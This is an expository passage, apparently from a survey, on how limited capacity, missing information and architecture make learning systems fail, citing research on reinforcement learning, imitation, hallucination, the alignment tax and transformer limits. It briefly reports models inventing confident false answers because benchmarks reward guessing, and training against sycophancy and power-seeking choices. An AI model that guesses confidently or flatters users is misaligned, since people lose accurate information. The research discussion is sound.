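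Suppose two states have true values of 0 and 10. If the approximator has a separate parameter for each state, the best estimates are 0 and 10 for any positive weights. If the states share one parameter, the best estimate is the weighted average, which is 1 if the first state has 90% of the weight and 9 if the second does. With enough data and training, the weights therefore matter only when the approximator class is restricted.

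In reinforcement learning the weights also change as the agent learns, because a new policy visits different states. Young and Sutton (2020), in *Understanding the Pathologies of Approximate Policy Evaluation when Combined with Greedification*, show that this can lead to the worst expressible policy. In their example, an agent chooses between two paths:

- The left path goes through B and then D, and pays +1 followed by −1, for a total of 0.
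- The right path goes through C and then E, and pays −1 followed by +3, for a total of 2.

The true values are 0 for B, −1 for D, 2 for C and 3 for E. The approximator gives one estimate to both B and E, and another to both C and D. The agent estimates values under its current policy, then takes the path whose first state has the higher estimate.

If the agent goes right, it visits only C and E, and estimates them correctly at 2 and 3. But B shares its estimate with E, so B appears to be worth 3, and the agent switches to the left path. There it learns that B is worth 0 and D is worth −1. Since C shares its estimate with D, the right path now appears to be worth −1, and the agent stays on the left. If it starts by taking the right path with probability ρ, the estimates are 3ρ for B and 3ρ − 1 for C, so the left path looks better by 1 whatever the value of ρ.

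Different weights would fix this without changing the approximator. The agent chooses by comparing its estimates for B and C. If these states had 90% of the weight in their pairs, the estimates would be 0.3 for B and 1.7 for C, and the agent would go right. Weighting by visits can't produce this result, because the agent visits both states on a path equally often.

Young and Sutton found similar behaviour in small neural networks. With four hidden units, a DQN agent learned to perform well on a version of this problem, though slowly. With two hidden units, 23 of the 30 runs settled on the worse path, and in the other seven the agent kept switching between paths. This failure also occurs when the agent learns from complete returns, so unlike delusional bias, it does not depend on backing up estimates from later states. A policy-gradient method that uses only complete returns avoids it, because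 the best expressible policy is always a stable point of that method. The method can still get stuck at a worse policy, and its updates are noisier.

The agent on the left path has a correct reward, and its policy class contains the better choice. But it consistently chooses the worse outcome, so it could appear to have the wrong objective.

### Bounded optimality

To judge a limited agent fairly, an evaluator needs a standard that it could meet. Russell and Subramanian (1995), in *Provably Bounded-Optimal Agents*, propose one called *bounded optimality*. They describe an agent's behaviour by a function f from everything it has observed so far to an action. V(f, E) is the expected value of that behaviour over a set of environments E, measured by a utility function that belongs to the designer. A perfectly rational agent has the best function of all:

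f_opt = argmax V(f, E), over all functions f

A real machine M can run only some programs, and each takes time to choose an action. A bounded-optimal agent runs the best program that its machine can run:

l_opt = argmax V(l, M, E), over all programs l for M

A chess program could in principle find the best move by searching to the end of the game, but under tournament rules it would run out of time long before it finished. No program can play perfectly on an ordinary computer under these rules. But a computer with 8 megabytes of program memory can hold only finitely many programs, and at least one of them has the best expected results.

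Russell and Subramanian also analyse a machine that must sort each piece of mail before the next arrives. Suppose it has three sorting rules, of quality 0.2, 0.5 and 0.7, which take 2, 5 and 7 seconds. They prove that with a fixed deadline, the best program runs only the highest-quality rule that finishes in time. If the deadline is six seconds, a bounded-optimal sorter uses the rule of quality 0.5, because the better rule takes too long.

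Bounded optimality resembles the idea of the best expressible policy, but it also takes into account the time a program needs to decide. It separates losses due to the machine from losses due to training. In the corridor, the policy with p = 0.59 is bounded-optimal for an agent that can't tell the cells apart and has no memory, while the policy with p = 0.95 is not. In the four-state example, the bounded-optimal policy has a value of 0.5, and Q-learning's policy has a value of 0.3. A better training method could raise the value from 0.3 to 0.5, but reaching 2 would require a different approximator.

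The standard depends heavily on what the agent's limits are. *On the Convergence of Bounded Agents* (Abel, Barreto and colleagues, 2023) defines a *bounded agent* as one with a finite number of internal states, a rule for updating its state after each observation, and a policy that depends only on that state. The corridor agent has one internal state. With two, it could alternate between right and left, starting with right, and reach the goal in three steps. This single bit of memory would improve the best achievable reward from −11.7 to −3 and make the best policy deterministic instead of random.

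Bounded optimality is hard to use as a practical test because nobody knows the best program for most realistic machines and tasks. Russell and Subramanian construct provably bounded-optimal agents only for a simple class of machines. A bounded-optimal agent can also be misaligned. The best corridor agent still takes almost four times as many steps as its designer would like, and if each step did some damage, the extra steps would add to it even though no better agent was possible.

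### Agents smaller than their world

Engineers can often reduce these problems by building a larger agent, but the *big world hypothesis* (Javed and Sutton, 2024) suggests that this will never remove them entirely. The hypothesis is that in many decision problems the agent is orders of magnitude smaller than its environment (*On Zero-Shot Reinforcement Learning*, 2025). More computing power does not close the gap, because the world grows more complex at the same time, in part because it contains other agents that also get larger.

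If this is right, common benchmarks may make limits look less important than they are. Young and Sutton note that an Atari game typically takes up 2 to 4 kilobytes, while leading agents of the time had over a million parameters, which took up more than 4,000 kilobytes. The modest gains from ConQUR on Atari may therefore understate the effect of delusional bias in larger environments, although no one has shown this.

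Lewandowski, Ramesh and colleagues (2025), in *The World Is Bigger!*, formalise the idea mathematically by placing the agent inside its environment. Their example is Conway's Game of Life, an infinite grid in which each cell turns on or off according to its eight neighbours. The grid can run any computation, so a finite patch of it can act as an agent. However large the patch is, the rest of the grid is larger. They prove that such an agent can only partly observe its environment, which has infinitely many states.

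They also propose an objective called *interactivity*, which rewards an agent for behaviour that keeps getting more complex but stays predictable from its past experience. An agent that stops learning is always suboptimal on this objective. Their experiments measure how much lower an agent's prediction errors are when it keeps learning than when it stops. Greater capacity did not always help in practice. Deep linear networks sustained more interactivity as they grew, but the more usual nonlinear networks struggled to sustain it.

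Interactivity rewards continued learning by design, so these results don't show that every fixed policy falls short on ordinary tasks. A thermostat is vastly smaller than the world but can still control a room's temperature well. The size of the environment matters only to the extent that good behaviour depends on details the agent can't represent. *Toward Agents That Reason About Their Computation* (2025) adds that an agent that needs to keep adapting may use its resources badly in new situations if its way of computing is fixed.

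*On Zero-Shot Reinforcement Learning* contrasts the big world hypothesis with Huh and colleagues' Platonic representation hypothesis that large models converge towards a shared representation of reality. If that is true, an agent trained in a good enough learned simulation should work in the real world without further training. Both hypotheses could be true, because a model could capture the world's general structure and still be too small for many of its details.

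An agent that sees only part of its environment also has fewer mathematical guarantees. Most proofs about reinforcement learning assume that the current state contains everything relevant to what happens next. Kara (2026), in *Reinforcement Learning with Function Approximation for Non-Markov Processes*, drops this assumption and studies approximators that are linear in their parameters. Under certain conditions, estimates of a fixed policy's value still converge. If the agent remembers only a limited stretch of its past, the error in those estimates comes partly from the approximator and partly from the limited memory.

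Q-learning has no such general guarantee, with or without the assumption. Kara identifies special cases in which it converges, including one where the approximator sorts states and actions into groups and learns one value for each group. Even when Q-learning converges, the resulting policy can be poor. Young and Sutton's approximator also groups states, and if their agent tries both paths equally often, Q-learning converges to a value of 2 for the group containing B and 0 for the group containing C, so the greedy policy still takes the worse path.

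## Supervised learning with too little capacity or information

Supervised learning trains a policy to reproduce the answers in a set of examples, such as the right label for each photograph. It involves no backups and no choice of which states to visit, so the failures of Q-learning do not arise. But when a model cannot get every example right, the training loss largely determines which ones it gets wrong.

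### Where a small model's errors fall

A toy model illustrates the effect. Suppose that 99% of cases are common and 1% are rare, and that the two kinds share a fixed capacity C. If one kind gets a share c, the error rate on it is e^(−c). Training that minimises the average error gives the common cases the share c that minimises

0.99e^(−c) + 0.01e^(−(C − c))

A little more capacity is equally useful to common and rare cases when the common cases get c = (C + ln 99)/2, where C is the total capacity and ln 99 is about 4.6. If C is below 4.6, this formula makes c larger than C, so the best allocation gives all the capacity to the common cases.

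| Capacity | Share for common and rare cases | Error on common cases | Error on rare cases | Average error |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 4, lowest average error | 4 and 0 | 0.018 | 1 | 0.028 |
| 4, even split | 2 and 2 | 0.135 | 0.135 | 0.135 |
| 8, lowest average error | 6.3 and 1.7 | 0.002 | 0.18 | 0.004 |
| 8, even split | 4 and 4 | 0.018 | 0.018 | 0.018 |

A designer who cares equally about both kinds of case would choose the even split, but the average loss weights each kind by how often it occurs. With C = 20, both errors are below 0.0005 under either weighting, so the choice makes little practical difference. With C = 4, weighting by frequency produces a model that fails on every rare case. The weighting of states in reinforcement learning is analogous, and it matters only when states share parameters.

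Overall accuracy also understates the loss on rare cases. Reducing C from 8 to 4 lowers overall accuracy from 99.6% to 97.2%, but it lowers accuracy on the rare cases from 82% to zero.

### Compressed image classifiers

Engineers often *prune* a network, removing most of its weights so it can run on a phone. In *What Do Compressed Deep Neural Networks Forget?* (2019), Hooker, Courville and colleagues found that networks with very different numbers of weights had similar overall accuracy but behaved quite differently on a small subset of images.

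Hooker, Moorosi and colleagues (2020), in *Characterising Bias in Compressed Models*, asked whether the new errors fall on under-represented groups. They trained networks to tell whether a celebrity in a photograph has blond hair. Removing 95% of the weights lowered accuracy only from 94.73% to 93.39%. Their figures for men and women imply these error rates:

| Error | Full network | 95% of weights removed |
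|---|---|---|
| Labels a non-blond man blond | 0.9% | 1.4% |
| Labels a non-blond woman blond | 4.1% | 4.4% |
| Misses a blond man | 63% | 68% |
| Misses a blond woman | 19% | 27% |

The researchers emphasise the first two rows, where the error rate rose by about 50% for men and 6% for women, and conclude that compression sacrifices infrequent attributes to preserve overall performance. But the rare group in these photographs is blond men, not non-blond men. Blond men make up 0.85% of the training images, compared with 14% for blond women. Pruning raised the error rate on blond men by about 5 percentage points, less than the 8 points for blond women. The total error rate rose by about a quarter for both men and women.

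Compression clearly harms performance on some cases more than others, but this experiment only partly supports the idea that performance falls most on the rarest cases. Accuracy on blond men may have had less room to fall because the full network already missed most of them.

Factors other than rarity also matter. *Pruning has a disparate impact on model accuracy* (Tran, Kim and colleagues, 2022) attributes the uneven damage to differences between groups in gradient size and in distance from the decision boundary, where the predicted label changes. This fits another finding by Hooker and colleagues, that on images where full and heavily pruned networks usually disagreed, even the full networks were right only about half the time, which is chance level for two labels. Under-represented attributes were unusually common among these images.

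### When larger models do worse on rare cases

Sagawa, Raghunathan and colleagues (2020) found in *An Investigation of Why Overparameterization Exacerbates Spurious Correlations* that adding capacity worsened performance on the rare cases, whereas the toy model suggests it should help. They used the same celebrity photographs and varied the width of the network. Their training loss gave equal total weight to each combination of hair colour and gender, so each error on a blond man counted heavily.

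The narrowest network could not fit all of its training images, and its error on new images was 25.6% in the group where it did worst. Networks wide enough to fit every training image had a lower average error, but their worst-group error was above 60%. Another task was to distinguish waterbirds from landbirds in pictures where the background usually matched the bird. The best small model had a worst-group error of 26.6%, compared with at least 42.4% for models that fitted all the training data.

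Gender and background are *spurious cues*, meaning that they correlate with the label in most of the data but don't determine it. Large models can rely on such a cue and memorise the exceptions. Suppose the background gives the right label for 990 of 1,000 training images, while the bird's shape, which is harder to read, gives it for 900. A model that uses the background has to memorise only 10 images, compared with 100 for one that uses the shape. Both can reach zero training error, but training tends to favour the solution that needs less memorising. Memorising those 10 images doesn't help with new ones, so the model still misclassifies waterbirds on land.

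Simulations supported this explanation. When Sagawa and colleagues either replaced the spurious features with noise or made the groups equal in size, a large model had the lowest worst-group error.

The two sets of results are compatible because they come from different training losses. Sagawa and colleagues found that without extra weight on rare groups, worst-group error was high at every model size. A small network did better only when the loss gave those groups enough weight, because it could not lower that loss by memorising and had to learn features that worked for every group. Once a large network fits every training example, the weights have little effect because there is almost no loss left to weight. Sagawa and colleagues show that, for a simplified linear model, training ends at the same classifier with or without the weights.

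The toy model misses this because it assumes that capacity directly lowers error on new cases. In practice, extra capacity reduces approximation error but can leave a large estimation error on groups with few examples. Removing examples can help when reweighting them does not. Sagawa and colleagues discarded images until all groups were the same size, which left 3.4% of the celebrity data. A large network trained on the remainder had a worst-group error of 15.1% and an average error of 11.1%, compared with 25.6% and 11.3% for the small network trained on all the data.

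Using a spurious cue may even be the best policy under the specified objective. *Spurious Correlations in High Dimensional Regression* (2025) proves, for a class of regression models, that relying on such a cue can lower the loss on new data that resemble the training data. Relying on the cue is harmful when it stops working, or when the cases where it misleads matter more to the designer than their weight in the average loss reflects.

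### Imitating a better-informed teacher

A policy of any size can also fall short because its input lacks information it needs. This often happens in *imitation learning*, where a student policy learns to copy a teacher's actions. In a driving simulator, for example, the teacher may be a program with access to the full map, while the student has only a camera.

Suppose a tree stands directly ahead, and the teacher knows which side of it is clear. Half the time it steers 30 degrees left, and half the time 30 degrees right. The student sees only the tree, so it has to use the same steering angle u in both situations. Counting left as negative, its expected squared error is

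½(u + 30)² + ½(u − 30)² = u² + 900

The squared error is lowest at u = 0, so the student drives into the tree, which the teacher never does. In general, the action that minimizes squared error is the average of the teacher's actions, given what the student can see.

A different loss changes what gets averaged. If the student outputs a probability q(a) for each action a, the usual loss is cross-entropy. Let p(a) be the teacher's probability of choosing a, averaged over every situation that looks the same to the student. The expected loss is then

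−Σ p(a) log q(a), summed over actions

and its minimum is at q = p. The student therefore goes left or right with equal probability. It misses the tree but takes the blocked side half the time. Slowing down might be the best choice for a driver who cannot see which side is clear, but the student never learns it because the teacher never needs to do it.

*Bridging the Imitation Gap by Adaptive Insubordination* (Weihs, Jain and colleagues, 2020) proves the cross-entropy result for students that can express any function of what they see. It calls the difference between the student's policy and the teacher's the *imitation gap*. In one example, an agent faces four doors. The first gives a reward of 1 but needs a fixed code that the agent can only find by trial and error. Of the other three, one gives 2 and two give −2, and the good door changes from episode to episode. The teacher knows which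 door is good and always opens it. A student that copies the teacher picks one of the three at random and gets −2/3 on average, although it would get 1 by entering the code every time.

In another example, the agent starts in the middle of a corridor with the goal at one end. The teacher knows which end, but the student can see only a short distance. A perfect imitator moves left or right at random until it can see an end. If the ends are 10 steps away and the student can see one step, it needs 91 steps on average to reach the goal. Walking in one direction and turning back if the goal isn't there takes 19 steps on average.

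In a two-dimensional version, 25 students were trained for each combination of how far the teacher and the student could see. Students did almost as well as possible when they could see as far as the teacher. Performance fell sharply when the teacher could see even slightly further, although the largest differences did not always produce the worst students.

One remedy is to imitate the teacher only where the student can reproduce its actions, and to learn from reward elsewhere. A second output of the network learns purely by imitation, and the method weights imitation by e^(−αd), where d is how much this output still differs from the teacher and α is a chosen constant. Imitation therefore counts less where the difference is large. In the door experiments, this method earned the full reward of 1, compared with 0 for reinforcement learning alone and −0.59 for imitation alone. On a realistic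 navigation task, it reached the target in 88% of trials, compared with 79% for reinforcement learning alone and 77% for imitation alone. On a harder object-finding task, it succeeded slightly less often than reinforcement learning alone.

The same problem arises in *self-distillation* of language models, where one model serves as both student and teacher. The student attempts a problem, and the teacher, which also sees a worked solution, gives a probability for each possible next token of that attempt. The student is then trained to match these probabilities. *Overcoming Scaling Limits in On-Policy Self-Distillation for LLM Reasoning* (Hossain, Kousar and Tourni, 2026) shows that the student can again at best learn the average of the teacher's probabilities over the solutions it cannot see. The remaining loss equals the *mutual information* between the teacher's next token and the hidden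 solution, which measures how much knowing the solution helps predict that token.

One experiment measured the teacher's advantage by cutting off failed attempts at mathematics problems partway and letting the model continue. With 1.7 billion parameters, the model reached the right answer 77% of the time when it could see the solution and 37% when it could not. With 4 billion, the figures were 67% and 50%. On attempts that had originally succeeded, the difference was at most four points. A larger student can therefore work out more of what the teacher knows, which narrows the gap but also leaves it less to gain from the teacher. The benefit of ordinary self-distillation fell from 3.05 points at 1.7 billion parameters to 0.14 at 8 billion. Training mostly on attempts with correct final answers improved results by 3.2 to 3.8 points at all three sizes, though it required generating more attempts.

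Imitation can fail even when the student has all the information it needs to succeed. *PAST* (2026) gives a small proof using a task where the student writes T binary digits and passes if they are all the same. The student could always pass by repeating its own first digit, but it starts by choosing every digit at random. The teacher is given the last digit of the student's attempt and repeats it at every position, so it always passes. At each position, that last digit is equally likely to be 0 or 1 given what the student has written so far. The teacher's average target therefore matches the student's existing random choice, so the student learns nothing and passes with probability 2^(1−T), or about 0.2% for ten digits.

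### Confident answers without knowledge

Averaging can also make a student answer questions when it does not know the answer. Suppose a teacher sees each person's birthday and always states it. For a person the student knows nothing about, the teacher's answers average to a probability of about 1/365 on each date and zero on "I don't know". The student learns to match this average, so it always gives a date, picked roughly uniformly at random.

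*DAPD* (2026) argues that self-distillation encourages models to make confident predictions without the information needed to support them. Giving the student and the teacher matching information reduced the effect. *Look Before You LEAP* (2026) examines vision models whose teachers see a crop of the relevant image. On a standard test, four published methods made models with 4 billion parameters accept false claims about images more often, by 7.7 to 14.3 percentage points, and models with 9 billion parameters by 0.8 to 10.5 points. However, *One Symptom, Three Levers* (2026), a critical review, reports that showing the teacher the same information hidden from the student can harm models trained to reason at length but help ordinary instruction-following ones.

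Training on ordinary text has a similar effect because people who write down a date of birth usually know it. Kalai, Nachum and colleagues (2025), in *Why Language Models Hallucinate*, study *hallucinations*, which are plausible but false statements. They consider arbitrary facts that follow no pattern, so that a model cannot work out one it has not seen. Let s be the share of training examples whose fact appears exactly once, N the number of examples, and E the number of wrong answers to each question. With probability at least 99%, the error rate of a model trained only to predict text is at least

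s − 2/E − (35 + 6 ln N)/√N − δ

Here δ measures how far the model's probabilities are from actual frequencies, and it is usually small after this kind of training. For birthdays, E is 364. If s is 20%, N is 100 million and δ is zero, the model gives a false birthday at least 18% of the time. The share of facts seen once matters because it indicates how many facts are missing from the data.

This bound comes from missing data, but a limited policy class can have the same effect. Kalai and colleagues give the example of a trigram model, which predicts each word from the two before it. The correct completion of "She lost it and was completely out of" is "her mind", and the correct completion of "He lost it and was completely out of" is "his mind". The model's input is only "out of" in both cases, so it must be wrong at least half the time across the two prompts, however much text it trains on.

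False answers are still avoidable. A program that looks up answers to a fixed list of questions and replies "I don't know" to everything else never makes anything up. In the terms used earlier, not knowing a birthday is an inability, but inventing one when the model could have said it didn't know can be a wrong aim.

Later training could teach a model to admit ignorance, but common benchmarks reward guessing instead. If a right answer scores one point and anything else scores zero, a guess with a 10% chance of being right scores 0.1 points on average, which is more than admitting ignorance does. Kalai and colleagues examined ten popular benchmarks and found that nine gave no credit for admitting ignorance. They propose stating a confidence threshold t in each question and deducting t/(1 − t) points for each wrong answer. With t = 0.9 the deduction is 9 points, so guessing raises the expected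 score only if the model is more than 90% sure.

### The alignment tax

If behaviours compete for capacity, teaching a model to behave well might make it lose other abilities. Researchers call this loss the *alignment tax*. An early and influential measurement appeared in Anthropic's *Training a Helpful and Harmless Assistant with Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Bai, Jones and colleagues, 2022). The researchers asked people to choose between two replies, trained a model to predict their choices, and used its scores as the reward for training language models. After this training, small models did much worse on a wide range of language tests. Models with 13 and 52 billion parameters did better on tests without worked examples in the prompt and as well as before on tests with them. The researchers warned that studying only small models could be misleading.

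The result looks like the toy model, with good behaviour and general ability sharing C. But a network may also lose an ability because new training overwrites it, even if the network has room for both. Bai and colleagues point to evidence that larger models forget less when they learn something new. In its review of related work, *Toward Alignment Scaling Laws* (Canale, 2026) notes that mixing ordinary text back into training, or averaging the weights of models, can reduce the tax. Neither method adds parameters to the finished model, which suggests that at least part of the loss was forgetting.

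Canale's own experiments compare models from 0.5 to 72 billion parameters using the same training recipe. The training was meant to stop the models from choosing false answers, agreeing with whatever the user believed, or preferring risky options such as seeking power. Only the smallest model lost general knowledge, as measured by a standard multiple-choice test. On false answers and risky options, it reached the target while losing no more than two points on that test in only one of six runs. The smallest model in another family, with 0.6 billion parameters, never reached either target. These findings broadly agree with the 2022 result, but the tax disappeared at a much smaller model size. The models also differed in their original training, so size may not explain the whole difference.

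Some apparent limits of small models are engineering faults. Haque, Islam and Karray (2026), in *Towards Robust Reinforcement Learning for Small-Scale Language Model Agents*, trained models with 70 to 410 million parameters and found that common software sometimes left the trainable weights frozen without warning. Low-precision arithmetic also caused numerical overflow in models below 200 million parameters. They argue that, once these faults are fixed, success depends on an informative reward and a model that already writes fluently, not on the parameter count. Size still matters indirectly, because the larger models in each family they tested were more fluent.

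*aiXamine* (2026), a broad comparison of language models, found that safety scores rose with model size up to about 4 billion parameters and then levelled off. It suggests that smaller models may lack the capacity to generalise safety principles, but attributes most of the difference between models to how developers trained them.

Safety training can still substantially reduce larger models' abilities. *Safety Tax* (2025) trained a reasoning model with 32 billion parameters to refuse harmful requests. Its average accuracy on reasoning tests fell by about 7% with one safety dataset and 31% with another, DirectRefusal. The model was more than twice the size at which Bai and colleagues had found no such loss, though the training method and the abilities tested were both different.

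The data seem to matter more than capacity here. *Mitigating Safety Tax via Distribution-Grounded Refinement in Large Reasoning Models* (2026) trained a model with 7 billion parameters on DirectRefusal, and its average reasoning accuracy fell from 57.8% to 18.5%. With a refined version of the same data, accuracy fell only to 48.7%, and the model was about as safe or safer. Since the model was the same size in both cases, a lack of capacity can explain at most 9 of the 39 points lost. *Alignment Pretraining* (2026) changed the data earlier, adding text about well-behaved AI to a model's initial training data. This improved the model's behaviour but lowered its average benchmark performance by 2 to 4 points.

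## Limits set by architecture: depth, vector size, memory and input format

Architecture also limits modern language systems, though in subtler ways than it limits the word-counting email filter. The number of layers limits how many steps a model can take before it writes a word. The size of a search system's vectors limits which combinations of documents it can return. An agent can lose an instruction when its context grows too long, and the input format doesn't mark which text is an instruction.

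### A fixed number of steps per token

Almost all large language models are *transformers*. A transformer turns each token of its input into a list of numbers, called a vector, and passes these vectors through a fixed stack of layers. In each layer, an operation called *attention* gives every position a weighted average of information from other positions, and a small network then transforms each position's result separately. A model with 60 layers performs these two steps 60 times, whether the question is easy or hard. After the last layer, the model outputs a probability for each possible next token.

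Transformers are fast to train because a computer can process all the positions in a layer at once. *The Parallelism Tradeoff* (Merrill and Sabharwal, 2022) proves that this design also limits what a transformer can compute. It compares transformers to *threshold circuits*, which are networks of gates that each check whether at least, or at most, k of their inputs are 1. A gate that checks for "at most 3" outputs 0 for the input 110011, which contains four 1s. TC⁰ is the class of problems that such circuits can solve with a fixed number of layers and a number of gates that grows no faster than some power of the input length.

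Their proof assumes that the numbers inside the transformer have a precision proportional to log n bits, where n is the number of input tokens. A transformer can then solve only problems in *uniform* TC⁰, a version of the class in which a simple program can generate the circuit for every input length. *Transformers in Uniform TC⁰* (2024) obtains similar bounds for precision far higher than is practical, so increasing precision is not a practical way to avoid the limit.

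To show that a particular problem is out of reach, Merrill and Sabharwal need a further assumption that some larger class really is larger than uniform TC⁰:

| Problem | Assumption |
|---|---|
| Solving a system of linear equations | Uniform TC⁰ differs from P, the problems a computer can solve in time bounded by a power of the input length |
| Deciding whether a given grammar can generate a given string | The same |
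| Deciding whether any setting of true and false satisfies a logical formula | Uniform TC⁰ differs from NP, the problems whose solutions a computer can check in such time |

These results concern exact answers on sufficiently long inputs. A transformer may well solve three equations in three unknowns, but no fixed number of layers would be enough for systems of every size.

### Shortcuts for step-by-step tasks

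Many tasks seem to need one step per input. Suppose a model reads a record that states, for each minute, whether someone pressed a light switch, and must work out whether the light is on. The obvious method updates the state after each entry:

q_t = δ(q_(t−1), σ_t)

Here q_t is the state after t entries, σ_t is the latest entry, and δ is the update rule. A transformer with far fewer layers than entries can't update the state one entry at a time in a single pass. But it can count the presses and check whether the total is odd, because attention can add up many entries in a single layer.

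*Transformers Learn Shortcuts to Automata* (Liu, Ash and colleagues, 2022) calls a method of this kind a *shortcut* and proves that one exists for every process with finitely many states. The general method merges steps 1 and 2 into a single rule that gives the finishing state for each starting state, does the same with steps 3 and 4 and each later pair, and then keeps merging the resulting rules in pairs until one rule covers every step. Ten rounds are enough for 1,000 steps, because each round doubles the number of steps a rule covers and 2¹⁰ is 1,024.

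A transformer with a fixed number of layers can track many processes at any length. For example, it can track the order of four cups on a table as someone keeps swapping them. With five cups, it can't do this at the same logarithmic precision and a reasonable width unless TC⁰ equals NC¹. NC¹ is the class of problems that circuits of two-input gates can solve with a depth proportional to the logarithm of the input length.

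Liu and colleagues trained small transformers, with 1 to 16 layers, on 19 such processes using sequences of 100 inputs. For every process, the best of 20 training runs was more than 99% accurate on new sequences of the same kind. The networks couldn't have memorised the answers, because they trained on at most a million sequences, a tiny fraction of those possible.

In training on the equivalent of the light-switch task, half of the steps were presses on average. The shortcuts became less accurate as the rate of presses in testing moved away from a half, and much less accurate on sequences longer than those in training. This is probably because a network that counts presses must also learn which totals are odd, and training gave it almost no examples of totals far from the average. At a rate of a half, a sequence of 100 entries usually contains 40 to 60 presses, and fewer than one in a billion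 contains 80 or more. Recurrent networks, which store a state and update it after each input, stayed perfectly accurate.

The limit on depth contributes indirectly to the failure at unfamiliar rates, by leading training to a method that depends on an extra quantity, the count, which the training data only partly cover. Approximation error does not explain the failure, since transformers of this size can express an exact solution for 100 inputs. An evaluator who tested the network on ordinary sequences would find it almost perfect and might wrongly conclude that it follows the switch step by step.

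### Writing out the steps

A model can avoid the limit on depth by writing down the state after each entry. Choosing the next token then requires only the last written state and the next entry, so it takes a few layers however long the record is. Each written token becomes part of the input for the next one, so with L layers and m written tokens, information can pass through up to L × m layers in sequence. With 60 layers and 1,000 tokens, that is 60,000 layers. Merrill and Sabharwal therefore limit their bound to models that do not read their own output.

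Liu and colleagues also tested this remedy. They trained transformers to write out intermediate states and to favour recent tokens, and these models stayed perfectly accurate at new press rates and on longer sequences.

Written reasoning helps only if the model writes enough of it. If an operator limits reasoning to ten tokens per question, the number of layers the model can apply in sequence grows about tenfold but is still fixed, so the bound still applies. Mistakes also carry over from step to step. A model that gets each step right 99.9% of the time completes 1,000 steps without an error only 37% of the time, unless it checks its work.

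The networks in these experiments were small even for 2022. Current leading models write long reasoning before they answer hard questions, so the bound limits what they can compute per token but not what they can eventually work out. Anthropic's *A 2^o(n) Time Algorithm for 3-SAT* (2026) describes a new algorithm that an internal Claude model discovered for a restricted version of the logical-formula problem in the table above. Finding an algorithm is a different task from solving long formulas in a single pass, but the result shows that the bound is a poor guide to what a model can do when it can work at length.

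### Bounds that lost their support

The same discovery undermined a different group of limits. 3-SAT is the problem of deciding whether a logical formula can be true when each of its clauses has three variables, such as "a or b or not c". The *Exponential Time Hypothesis* was that every algorithm for 3-SAT takes at least 2^(cn) steps for n variables, for some constant c above zero. The strong version was that if clauses can be longer, no algorithm does much better than trying all 2ⁿ settings. OpenAI refuted the first hypothesis in October 2026, which also refuted the strong version because the strong version implies the first. Anthropic's refutation followed.

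*The Exponential Time Refutation* (Computational Complexity, 2026), by the complexity theorist Lance Fortnow, lists results that depended on these hypotheses. One is that, under the strong hypothesis, no algorithm can find two vectors at right angles among n vectors in much less than n² steps once the vectors have enough entries. Theorists have used this problem to argue that computing attention over n tokens also takes roughly n² steps. These arguments have lost their support, but their conclusions may still be true, as Fortnow notes about the consequences of both hypotheses in general.

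The refutation does not affect the bounds on depth, which rest on different assumptions. It also makes no practical difference for solving formulas. Szeider, in *OpenAI's claimed refutation of ETH*, calculates that OpenAI's algorithm tries every setting unless the formula has at least 2¹³¹⁰⁷¹ variables and clauses, far more than any computer can store.

### One vector per document

The size of a model's vectors also limits what it can represent, most clearly in search systems. An *embedding model* turns each document into one vector in advance, then turns each incoming query into a vector of the same size, d. The system scores each document by multiplying the matching entries of the query and document vectors and adding up the products. It returns the k documents with the highest scores.

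Suppose d is 1, so that each document is a single number x, and a query is a single number q. Four documents have the values 1, 2, 3 and 4, and the system returns the two with the highest value of q times x:

- If q is positive, it returns documents 3 and 4.
- If q is negative, it returns documents 1 and 2.
- If q is zero, all four documents tie.

Four documents form six pairs, but this system can return only two of those pairs. A user who needs documents 1 and 4 can't get that pair by rewording the query. Retraining could put different documents at the ends of the line, but the system could still return only two pairs.

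If all vectors have length 1, as in most leading systems, the four documents lie on a circle when d = 2. Only neighbours on the circle can be the top two results for a query, so only four of the six pairs are possible. With d = 3, all six are possible.

Weller, Boratko and colleagues (2025), in *On the Theoretical Limitations of Embedding-Based Retrieval*, prove a general limit. Suppose a system must be able to return every set of k documents out of n, and each document in the set must outscore every other document by at least 2γ. Two different sets then need query vectors at least 2γ apart, because each set contains a document that must outscore one from the other set. Only a limited number of vectors that far apart fit into d dimensions, which gives

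d ≥ ln C(n, k) / ln(1 + 1/γ)

where C(n, k) is the number of possible sets. For pairs from 1,000 documents, C(n, k) is 499,500. With γ = 0.1, the bound is 13.1/2.4, or about 5.5, so the vectors need at least 6 entries. Larger sets need far more:

| Documents | Sets of 2 | Sets of 100 | Sets of 1,000 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10,000 | 8 | 233 | 1,354 |
| 1 million | 12 | 425 | 3,296 |
| 100 million | 16 | 617 | 5,217 |

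Web-scale search systems mostly use vectors with fewer than 1,000 entries, and the largest in research have about 4,096. The number of entries needed is higher than the bound. Weller and colleagues adjusted the vectors directly to fit the right answers, without a language model, and needed more than 18 entries to cover all pairs from 100 documents, compared with a bound of 4. They estimate that 4,096 entries could cover all pairs from about 250 million documents, but this estimate comes from extending a curve far beyond the small cases it was fitted to.

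They also built LIMIT, a test made of very simple text. It has 50,000 documents, each listing things that one person likes, and 1,000 queries of the form "who likes X?" Exactly two documents answer each query, and all the answers come from the same 46 documents, which form 1,035 pairs. Leading embedding models struggled to place even 20% of the right documents among their first 100 results. In a version with only those 46 documents, the best model placed fewer than 60% of the right documents in its first two results.

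The theorem alone does not explain these scores, because vectors fitted directly to the answers solved the small version with only 12 entries, while the models had 1,024 to 4,096. Unfamiliar text does not explain them either, since training one model on similar examples raised the share of right documents in its first ten results only from near zero to 2.8%. Scores did improve with vector size, but Weller and colleagues suspect other weaknesses in the architecture. LIMIT is therefore better evidence that current embedding models use their vectors poorly than that they have reached the mathematical limit.

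Other kinds of search avoid the limit but have their own drawbacks. BM25, a keyword-matching method, in effect uses a vector with one entry for every word, and it scored close to perfectly on LIMIT. Its score on the small version fell by almost 90% when the researchers replaced the listed items with synonyms. Gemini 2.5 Pro read the 46 documents and all 1,000 queries together and answered every query correctly. A language model can't read a whole web index for each query, so engineers usually have one rerank the results of a faster search, which means it can't recover documents that the faster search missed.

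### Instructions lost from a long context

Gemini could compare the documents because they all fitted in its *context*, the text a model can use when it generates the next token. An agent working on a long task also relies on its context to keep track of the user's request. If an instruction drops out of the context, the model can't recover it from what remains, just as a chess model given only the current board can't determine whether the position has occurred before.

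An instruction can lose influence even while it is still in the context. Attention gives each token a weight proportional to e^s, where s is a score for how relevant the token seems, and the weights add up to 1. If the instruction has a score of s and the n other tokens each have a score of 0, its share of the attention is

e^s / (e^s + n)

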